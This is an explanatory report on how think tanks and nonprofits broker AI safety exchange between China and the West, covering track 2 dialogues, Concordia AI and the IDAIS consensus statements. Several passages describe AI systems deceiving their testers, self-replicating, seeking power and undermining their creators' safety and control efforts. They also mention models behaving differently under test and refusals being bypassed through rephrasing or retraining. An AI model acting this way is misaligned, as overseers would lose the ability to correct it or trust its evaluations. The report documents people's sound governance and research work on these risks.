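# Nongovernmental Intermediaries in AI Safety Exchange between China and the West

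## Why China and the West use nongovernmental intermediaries on AI safety

A nongovernmental intermediary in artificial intelligence (AI) safety is an organisation outside government that brings Chinese and Western experts together or carries knowledge between them. These intermediaries focus on preventing serious harm from advanced AI through accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of control (when people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system). China and the United States host the great majority of the leading AI companies and compete hard over the technology, and their governments have discussed its dangers only occasionally. Since the late 2010s, a handful of think tanks, nonprofits and university centres have held some of these discussions instead.

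Much of the intermediaries' work is arranging meetings. Organisers choose the guests and the agenda, and they often try to finish with a consensus statement that the participants agree on and sign.

Intermediaries also translate, and single words can cause difficulty. The Chinese phrase for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also covers AI security, meaning the protection of AI systems against attack. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, explains this to English readers. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records a difficulty with the same word among American and Chinese delegates who met in Beijing in October 2025. The delegates noted that Americans who speak of AI security mostly mean chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss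 of control, and that 安全 does not correspond neatly to this usage.

The difference affects how readers understand safety standards. China's first national standard on generative AI security, finalised in February 2024, requires developers to check at least 4,000 samples of a model's training data and reach a pass rate of 96 percent. Most of the standard concerns content. According to Concordia AI, it refers to deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks but includes no concrete measures against them. A Western reader who knew only the title would probably expect the standard to focus on those risks rather than on content.

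Introductions are harder to see from outside. A Chinese evaluator and a British one who meet at a forum can compare methods by email afterwards, and no published statement will show it. The public can see only the guest list. For example, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that its July 2026 forum in Shanghai brought together the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

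### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify such contacts by "track". Track 1 means talks between officials, such as the meeting of American and Chinese envoys in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 means talks among private individuals who do not speak for their governments, such as the long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, uses much the same definition. IAPS applies the term Track 1.5 to unofficial talks in which some government officials take part, such as a think-tank workshop attended by a serving diplomat.

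Track 2 dialogue lets people try out ideas without committing anyone. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, describes it as a channel for ideas that governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public. The private participants usually have ties to government, though. In May 2024, while the envoys' talks in Geneva were in the news, a group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand to discuss military AI. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, the American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. Another participant, a former senior US official, said the usual method was to go to old colleagues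 and "basically debrief over a beer".

That group's history also suggests how slowly such talks move. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the two sides had talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. In one exercise, a fictional country's weapon killed another country's pilot because of an algorithm error. The participants quickly realized that nobody in a real crisis would believe it was an accident. Shanahan thought this had persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond broad principles and discuss details of testing, but DefenseScoop quoted no Chinese participant on the point.

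Dialogues differ by subject as much as by track. Some concern weapons and national security, as in Thailand. Others deal with trade and technology. The October 2025 meeting in Beijing, for example, covered semiconductors, 6G and AI, and its delegates included former officials, academics and people from industry. Meetings of scientists about the risks of the most capable models began more recently.

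Concordia AI built a database of track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries, and published the totals on 14 May 2024 in *The State of AI Safety in China*. It found eight dialogues focused on AI since 2022, only two of which dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the time. It compared these with at least 40 dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone. AI dialogues therefore made up at most a fifth of all dialogues between China and Western countries, and probably much less, because the eight include dialogues with other Western countries and the 40 do not.

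Concordia AI found that participants in these dialogues were mainly foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives or specialists in neighbouring fields such as biosecurity. Such experts can discuss escalation and crisis communication very well but are less likely to know how a laboratory tests a model. The count is more than two years old, and Concordia AI has an interest in the result because it takes part in such dialogues and hoped to fill the gap it identified. Still, its figures are specific enough for others to check.

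### What testers would need to share

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A safety evaluation is a structured test that testers use to judge such a model's risk by examining what it can do, will do or refuses to do. For example, SALAD-Bench, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has more than 200 test questions in categories that include biological and chemical harms, cyberattack and psychological manipulation.

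A model's test score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out its full ability. A model may refuse a blunt question about a toxin but answer it after the tester rephrases it or retrains the model to stop refusing. Two teams can therefore test the same model on the same questions and reach different conclusions, and someone who sees only the scores will not know why.

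Evaluations matter most when developers act on the results. A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might decide not to release a model without extra protections if the model gives a novice real help towards making a pathogen. A red line is stricter. It marks a capability or behaviour that developers should never allow in an AI system, such as copying itself to other computers without permission.

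Agreeing on a red line is easier than agreeing on a test for whether a model has crossed it. The delegates in Beijing in October 2025 seem to have recognized this. They thought "interoperability of evaluation methods", which would let each side use the other's results, was a realistic near-term goal, and they did not ask for uniform standards.

### The gap in official channels

China is not in the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study and often test advanced AI models. The United States and the UK set up the first two institutes in late 2023, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by IAPS researchers, and the network followed in 2024. The UK's institute, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United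 States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*). Its members met in Seoul in 2026 to discuss the latest evaluation science with companies and civil society groups. China has had a self-described counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), since February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but CnAISDA does not take part as a member when the network compares methods.

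Direct talks between Washington and Beijing have not made up for this. After Geneva in 2024, the two governments did not agree on a new AI dialogue until May 2026 (covered in Concordia AI's newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue*). During that pause, the October 2025 delegates wrote that official engagement on digital issues was "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained" and that track 2 was often the only venue that still worked. People who attend track 2 meetings are likely to favor them, but the delay in official talks supports the delegates' view. Official exchange may now be increasing slightly. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, officials will take over some of the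 work that people outside government have done so far.

Secrecy is the other obstacle, and a private host does not remove it. IAPS warns that track 2 talks on advanced AI risk proliferation, meaning the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with more offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capability. They also risk unintended capabilities disclosure, which means accidentally revealing how far a country or developer has advanced. Discussing evaluations risks both, because a result can reveal what a model can do, and a full account of the elicitation behind it can teach a listener how to get the same ability out of another model. IAPS still thought many topics were safe to discuss, including lessons from risk assessments before release and the governance of evaluations.

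Governments also restrict exchange. The October 2025 delegates asked the United States to ease conference visas for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors and to avoid unjustified refusals, which suggests that some scholars could not get visas. China has introduced new export controls on AI. In October 2026, Concordia AI assured readers of its newsletter that these were "not the end of open weight", meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such controls do not necessarily forbid conversations between evaluators, but they probably make employers more careful about allowing them.

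Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and they can do so by not attending dialogues. This may partly explain why Concordia AI found so few industry representatives taking part, although organisers who prioritise diplomats and generals could also produce that result. The October 2025 delegates wanted future dialogues to include AI companies so that the subject would not be left to governments alone.

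### Three intermediaries

Three bodies come up again and again in this field. They are quite different kinds of thing.

| Body | Seat | Legal form | Start | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | United States | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | 2023, as a project of FAR.AI; independent by May 2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from around the world |
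| Concordia AI | Beijing | "Social enterprise" | Active by October 2023 | Reports on AI safety in China, forums, model tests, track 2 dialogues |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Washington and Beijing | None of its own; a joint project of a think tank and a university centre | October 2019 | Discreet talks on AI and national security |

The Safe AI Forum grew out of FAR.AI, a US research nonprofit that gave it a legal home until it had its own charitable status. FAR.AI announced the completed separation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), and its chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the new board in a personal capacity. The Forum's co-founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, had helped develop the first of the International Dialogues, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. In *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), Guest, Aird and Heide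 drew up best practices for organisers from research on comparable events and their own experience, and called such dialogues a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. American philanthropy pays for some of the work, including two Packard Foundation grants worth $450,000, listed on the foundation's page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

Concordia AI is harder to classify. The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) introduces it in *Brian TSE* (2025) as a Beijing-based social enterprise, a term that does not specify who owns the organisation or what it does with any profit. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, is a former J.P. Morgan banker who has also been affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a Western research group. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng worked at Peking University before joining and has been a writer for the International Scientific Report on the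 Safety of Advanced AI, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Careers like these are a large part of a broker's value because each side can find someone on the staff who knows its institutions from the inside, but they can also make each side question the broker's loyalties.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has no staff or legal existence apart from its two hosts. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), counts nine rounds by February 2024. In *From Geneva* (2026), Brookings commentators attribute the dialogue's survival to mutual interest, and explicitly not to mutual trust, because both governments could see that AI might set off an escalation neither intended. That explanation fits a dialogue about war, but it less obviously applies to one about laboratory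 methods, where a participant may have more to lose by being frank.

### What gets across, and who carries it

Each of these bodies might deliver a signed statement, a shared vocabulary, or a description of a test complete enough that an evaluator in the other country could run it and get the same result. The first two have some value but fall short of the third. The number of meetings an intermediary holds does not show which of these it has delivered.

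The reliability of intermediaries is also open to question. The people who run these dialogues write much of what the public can read about them, and few of their readers know both languages well enough to check. Even honest observers may report different things. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the Asia Society, a US nonprofit, reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that the Chinese authorities were still mainly concerned with controlling content, and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far. On 10 September, Concordia AI headed an issue of its newsletter "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". Both can be true, since a regulator may raise a danger while still spending most of its effort on other issues. But an official in London or Washington who had read only the first would take different proposals to Beijing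 from one who had read only the second.

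## The Safe AI Forum and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Between October 2023 and April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists met five times for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and participants signed a consensus statement each time. The Safe AI Forum runs the series. According to its *Our mission*, the forum also researches topics for cooperation, advises other nonprofits and holds workshops, but most outsiders know it for the dialogues. The statements are public, so anyone can track what participants asked for at each meeting and check whether governments or companies did it.

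### From FAR.AI project to independent nonprofit

FAR.AI organised the first dialogue with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts international discussions at a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists the aims as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments and preparing for more cooperation.

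The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting, and all four were still at the front of the group photograph in London in 2026. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Yao is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Russell founded CHAI. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (Tsinghua AIR).

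Fynn Heide was the press contact. According to FAR.AI's page *Fynn Heide*, he was then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he studied AI progress and policy in China, and had earlier researched Chinese technology policy at Sinolytics, Trivium China and the Mercator Institute for China Studies. He went on to lead the Forum.

FAR.AI's pages date the Forum's independence differently. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* puts it in the latter half of 2024, and Heide's page puts it in 2025. SCAI's biography *Fynn Heide* (2025), dated 26 April 2025, still describes the Forum as "fiscally sponsored" by FAR.AI, as it was when it started. According to FAR.AI's announcement of 1 May 2025, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, the Forum first obtained charitable status, and the two teams then moved its activities across. These two steps may explain the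 different dates. The Forum probably obtained charitable status in late 2024, and the move was complete by 1 May 2025. If so, the first three dialogues took place under FAR.AI, and the Forum ran only the Shanghai and London dialogues as an independent organization.

### The organisers' guide

Guest and colleagues published their guide for organisers on 31 October 2023, the day CHAI released the first dialogue's statement. Heide was one of the three authors, so the guide is the closest thing to a public account of the Forum's method. It draws on handbooks of track 2 diplomacy and on three earlier cases: the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons; the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering; and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. Guest and colleagues acknowledged that they had limited experience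 of AI safety dialogues.

Some of the advice comes from Pugwash's troubles. Pugwash took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism, and it seems to have lost credibility in the United States as a result. Guest and colleagues therefore wanted funding from foundations with no strong link to a political party and no reputation for being hawkish or dovish about the participating countries. According to IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

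They recommended the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They were less sure about hiding the guest list. Secrecy would protect people from political attack at home but make the event less credible, so they suggested naming only some of those present. In practice, the dialogues publish the names of signatories, which may leave out some attendees. Tsinghua AIR reported that more than 20 people came to the first dialogue and that only some of them signed.

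The guide recommended neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. The Forum has instead alternated the dialogues between Europe and China, and has held none in the United States. Alternation is a reasonable substitute because each side takes a turn as host, although Britain and Italy are American allies.

To overcome language barriers, the paper suggests using translators who know machine learning, and glossaries that explain how a term's meaning differs between English and Chinese. It also suggests that writing a glossary together could itself build cooperation, as it seems to have done for American and Chinese nuclear security specialists.

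They worried about three kinds of harm. First, talking about how dangerous AI could become might make listeners want more of it, a reaction they had seen repeatedly among policy people and researchers. Second, national security makes people think about winning, so they advised facilitators to avoid military uses of AI, including cyberattacks. Third, participants might lose influence at home if critics accused them of dealing with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. Inviting people from third countries and reminding everyone that participants spoke only for themselves would help with this last problem.

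The other harm was "capabilities diffusion", their name for proliferation. They proposed a rule against sharing technical specifics, some vetting of invitees, and a preference for conceptual questions. Guest and colleagues did not think the danger was large, because a researcher who wants to share such knowledge can already publish it. But the rule also limits what participants can share about testing, because the details of elicitation are technical specifics.

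### Oxford and Beijing

The table gives the dates and hosts of the five meetings. IDAIS dates the first to 31 October 2023, when the statement came out, but the participants had met on 18–20 October, according to Tsinghua AIR.

| Dialogue | Dates | Hosts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | The risks, and how to regulate them |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
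| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Safety assurance and verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, which appears in English and Chinese in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Only four are listed with Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang HongJiang of the Beijing Academy of AI. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers. Developers would also have to tell the authorities in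 advance how they expected their systems to behave in outside evaluations. This is a clever requirement because inaccurate predictions would show that a developer does not understand its own model.

The signatories also wanted red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one. Before deployment, and during training for the most advanced models, developers were to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would stay within the lines. The signatories did not define the red lines or specify what should satisfy a regulator.

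Much of this resembles the plan in the organisers' guide, which consisted of licences for large training runs, safety evaluations by third parties and the tracking of computing clusters. Guest and colleagues had taken that plan from well-known papers of the time, so the dialogue's first text mostly endorsed ideas already in circulation. The overlap does not prove that the organisers wrote the participants' conclusions, because many participants had probably read the same papers, and Guest and colleagues had warned organisers to let participants shape the result.

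The Chinese version is stronger than the English. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese version uses 将 ("will"). The English version says developers "should" satisfy regulators, but in the Chinese version they "must" (必须) prove their case to obtain the regulator's approval, which is closer to a licensing requirement. These differences fall on the two points a government would read most carefully, though they look like accidents of translation.

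Beijing supplied the missing definitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement. Unless people explicitly approve and help, no system should be able to copy itself, make itself better or create new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking. No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
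- Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception. No system should be able to make its designers or regulators consistently misjudge how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines.

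A tester could not apply these lines as written, because "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" each need a number or at least a worked example. The signatories recognised this and asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was a real risk of a system crossing them. Deception is the hardest case, because a model that can mislead its testers about the other four dangers may pass every test for them.

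The Beijing text also shifted the burden of proof to developers, who would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. It listed rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of acceptable evidence, but did not specify which of these very different standards developers would have to meet. An evaluation shows how a model behaved on the tasks that testers thought of, whereas a proof would also cover the tasks they missed.

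To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed that countries register large models and training runs, and that a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its rules. They repeated a demand from Oxford that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

About two dozen people signed in Beijing, and this time they included Chinese developers: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. No one from a Western company building frontier models signed. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, among them Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.ai. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). FAR.AI named none of them, and they may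 only have been polite to a visiting Turing Award winner.

### Venice and the safety case

Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) addressed what a developer would have to hand over. It proposed a "safety assurance framework", which is the most demanding proposal on evaluation from any of the five dialogues.

Experts first set early-warning thresholds, the capability levels at which a model may be crossing or approaching a red line. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them must submit a safety case before deployment. The signatories defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trains the model further or releases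 it.

The signatories asked for so much because they had little confidence in tests. They wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee the safety of advanced systems. Other engineers already meet similar demands. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, has to argue from the design that an accident is sufficiently unlikely, and cannot simply report that nothing has gone wrong so far.

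Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. After release, developers would monitor behaviour and keep shared databases of incidents. They would also build in automatic tests that shut a model down safely if someone ran it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

The signatories then raised the question of how one country could trust another's results, which the earlier texts had mostly passed over. They proposed international funds for research on verification, or ways to confirm a developer's evaluation results or another state's declaration of a large training run without exposing secrets. Possible methods included outside audits, software logs and mechanisms on AI chips. This was the proposal most relevant to exchange between China and the West, but also the furthest from practice, because the methods it depended on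 did not yet exist.

Two versions of the Venice text are in circulation. Nathan Gardels printed the recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which he co-founded. His version sets a target of a third of AI research and development for the new funds, where the statement has "a significant fraction". It also describes a safety case as showing a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner" and does not mention a quantitative analysis. A developer with a good qualitative argument might meet the standard in Gardels's version but not the statement's. Participants may have kept editing after the meeting, but the versions differ on points where the statement is supposed to be precise.

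IDAIS lists 31 signatories for Venice. They include Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first employee of a leading Western developer to sign, and Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body. With a serving official present, Venice was closer to track 1.5 than to track 2. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined for the second part, when the scientists presented their text to policy experts.

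### Shanghai and deception

The July 2025 dialogue ended the day before the World AI Conference opened in the same city. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the conference as China's flagship AI event and a hub for policy dialogues held alongside it, so the timing put the scientists near many officials and executives.

The Shanghai statement was entirely about deception, which had been the last of five red lines in the Beijing statement. The signatories now treated deception as something already happening rather than a danger to prevent. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples and case studies. A model has the capability if it can mislead its developers when someone sets it up to do so, and the propensity if it tends to mislead them without being set up. Propensity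 is harder to establish because a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

IDAIS summarises three demands. Developers should have to conduct rigorous safety evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its failures) and monitoring before and after release. Countries should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards. Verification was also the main concern at Venice. The call for safe design follows from the subject, since developers cannot rely on testing a finished model that may be able to deceive its testers.

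The 32 signatories included Bowman; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun; Brian Tse of Concordia AI; and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the event, is listed among the prominent attendees but not the signatories, although two researchers from his laboratory signed. His reasons are unknown. Guest and colleagues had predicted that Chinese participants' closer ties to government might limit what they could say, and they probably had in mind people like Zhou, who heads a major state-backed laboratory.

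The scientists met senior Chinese officials here too. On 24 July, during the dialogue, Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, received Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing and Nobel laureate who had signed the statement, and other experts. *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), the Shanghai Municipal Government's notice of the meeting, describes the guests as attendees of the World AI Conference and reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and encouraged experts to work together through the conference. If this was one of the meetings at which the scientists presented their warning about deception, the city and the organisers publicised different parts of the discussion.

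### The London declaration

The London dialogue at the Royal Society turned from the risk of AI systems escaping control to the risk of people misusing AI. The full text of the London Declaration, in English and an official Chinese translation, is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), whose title refers to preventing AI-enabled attacks from causing large-scale harm to society. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang signed the declaration along with many other researchers, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

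The declaration opens with a forecast that within a year, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. The signatories reported that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They expected the same pattern in biology, but more slowly. In two years, frontier systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

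The subject suited Washington and Beijing because the London participants wrote about cyberattacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, whom both governments have reason to fear. The participants could therefore recommend that states recognise a common threat, and single out the United States and China as having a special responsibility, without asking either country to discuss its own hackers. Guest and colleagues had named cyberattacks as a topic that would push people towards rivalry, but they were thinking of military use.

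On evaluation, the signatories made four proposals:

- Leading AI countries should each develop their own capacity to evaluate frontier systems for cyberattack capabilities.
- They should do the same for biological "uplift", meaning the extra help a model gives to someone attempting misuse, and should measure it for experts and non-experts separately.
- Governments and developers should jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to undergo testing before deployment, and the developer would delay its release.
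- For biology, authorities should adopt tiers of oversight like the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The relevant authorities would get early access to the riskiest models, so that developers would not make the important judgements alone.

The declaration proposes setting the cyber thresholds through a "legal compact" rather than voluntary promises alone, but it does not define the term. Because governments and developers would set the thresholds together, it might mean a contract between a state and its companies, but it could also mean a statute or a treaty. The Chinese term, 法律契约, is closest to "legal contract".

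The signatories paid particular attention to open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall one after release. They wanted developers to delay releasing models that had reached a cyber threshold. They also wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, though they conceded that this would only slow its spread. For closed models, they preferred identity checks, training models to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring use. The open-weight proposals would strongly affect Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights.

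Other recommendations concern defence. Developers should give trusted defenders early access to powerful models so that they can fix weaknesses before wider release. Governments should share signs of AI-enabled attacks with other countries, harden hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

Compared with the Venice statement, the London statement puts less emphasis on proof of safety and more on measures a government could take within a year. It drops the safety case and the phrase "red line". The second omission is odd, because the Beijing signatories had promised to build on their list of red lines at later dialogues. One of those lines forbade systems able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, and the London signatories described systems that can perform attacks which used to take specialists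 weeks. They did not discuss whether any system had crossed the Beijing line, and they had no agreed way to find out, because nobody had quantified "serious" or tested for "on its own".

The translation causes more trouble here than in 2023. The English text closes with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the official Chinese text gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The definitions of a non-state actor also differ. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and ability to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote covers actors without government authorisation. A private firm that hacks on a state's behalf could therefore count under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Such hacking is one of the most sensitive cybersecurity issues between the two countries, and readers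 of each text could believe that the other side had agreed to their version.

### What the statements are worth

Most of the people who could have acted on the statements did not sign them. The signatory lists for the first four dialogues include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The companies that do appear sent one or two people each, and a researcher such as Bowman cannot commit an employer. A chief executive such as Zhang Peng perhaps could, but the statements only recommend actions for states and developers in general, and do not commit any signatory's organisation. Guest and colleagues anticipated this problem. They advised organisers to ensure participants understood how little influence some of the others had, so that nobody would feel betrayed when a company acted against a statement its own scientist had signed.

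Guest and colleagues also supply a standard for success. After the Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the meeting's summary statement, and similar bodies in other countries did the same. The dialogues have had no result as clear as this. The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings do not mention any law or company policy that adopted a red line, the Venice safety case or the one-third spending target.

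The best evidence of adoption comes from Ya-Qin Zhang. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes him describing the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for many governments writing policies and regulations, including China's. Zhang is well placed to know, but he is one of the four convenors and gave no example.

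Some later Chinese texts resemble the statements. In December 2024, three months after Venice, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed voluntary safety commitments. But the Carnegie Endowment found that these closely resembled commitments the global industry was already making. Borrowing from those commitments is a simpler explanation than influence from the dialogues, and the Venice signatories had borrowed from the same voluntary policies. China also launched CnAISDA five months after the signatories praised safety institutes, though the timing alone is weak evidence of influence.

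Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, from July 2026, calls for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control" and warns that frontier AI may threaten critical infrastructure. The London signatories would have welcomed both points. However, the passage on security risks mentions monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response only in general terms, and sets no threshold that would trigger a test or delay a release. The dialogues may have helped make such language normal, but their more specific demands do not appear in the statement.

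The statements also give evaluators little practical guidance. They became much more specific about who should test, when, and who should see the results, but none includes a set of test questions, an elicitation method or a score that would count as a failure. The rule against technical specifics would tend to produce this omission, as would the need for 30 people from rival countries to agree on a text in three days.

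The organisers have a reasonable reply. Guest and colleagues expected a dialogue's influence to come mainly from participants talking privately to their own institutions, rather than from a published text. Some of that contact clearly continues between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and his colleagues. The effects of such conversations are almost impossible to measure from outside. Gardels defends the dialogues differently, arguing that disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have a moral authority that companies and governments lack, as the Pugwash scientists did. This argument applies better to Hinton and Bengio than to the founders of AI companies who also signed.

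Guest and colleagues had a more modest purpose for the public text. Each country may avoid safety measures because it believes the other will not reciprocate, and a joint statement shows that experts on both sides are worried. The dialogues have achieved this much. The signatures of Yao, Zhang and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, are evidence against any American claim that nobody in China takes loss of control seriously. They show what some senior Chinese figures were willing to sign publicly, though none of them could promise that a Chinese laboratory would run any tests.

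## Concordia AI's reports, newsletter and forums

Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed the scientists' Shanghai statement in 2025, but his organisation puts much of its effort into telling English readers what Chinese officials, companies and researchers are doing about AI safety, and bringing Western work on the subject to China. Readers who don't know Chinese depend on Concordia AI's choice of which events to report and how to describe them in English.

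### The staff and their contacts

Tse's colleague Kwan Yee Ng oversees Concordia AI's international safety and governance work and still writes for the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition lists Ng alongside researchers from Stanford, Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute (Rismani, McGlynn et al., 2026). Ng therefore helps write one of the main international texts on AI safety while working for a Beijing organisation, and can explain to Chinese colleagues how its conclusions were reached.

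Concordia AI also talks to the companies directly. In October 2026 a delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), which relays Politico's account of the visit, adds that the delegation met technology companies in New York and Washington, and appeared at an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and at events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

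According to Ng, the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Concordia AI can use published evidence to answer the question about companies and researchers, but only the Chinese leadership can say whether it would consider slowing down. Maxwell does not report what Tse and Ng replied.

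### Counting Chinese safety research

Concordia AI's best-known publications are the *State of AI Safety in China* reports, which began in 2023. It released the latest edition, with an interactive website, on 14 July 2026, three days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. In 2025 it also published a report on AI safety in Singapore.

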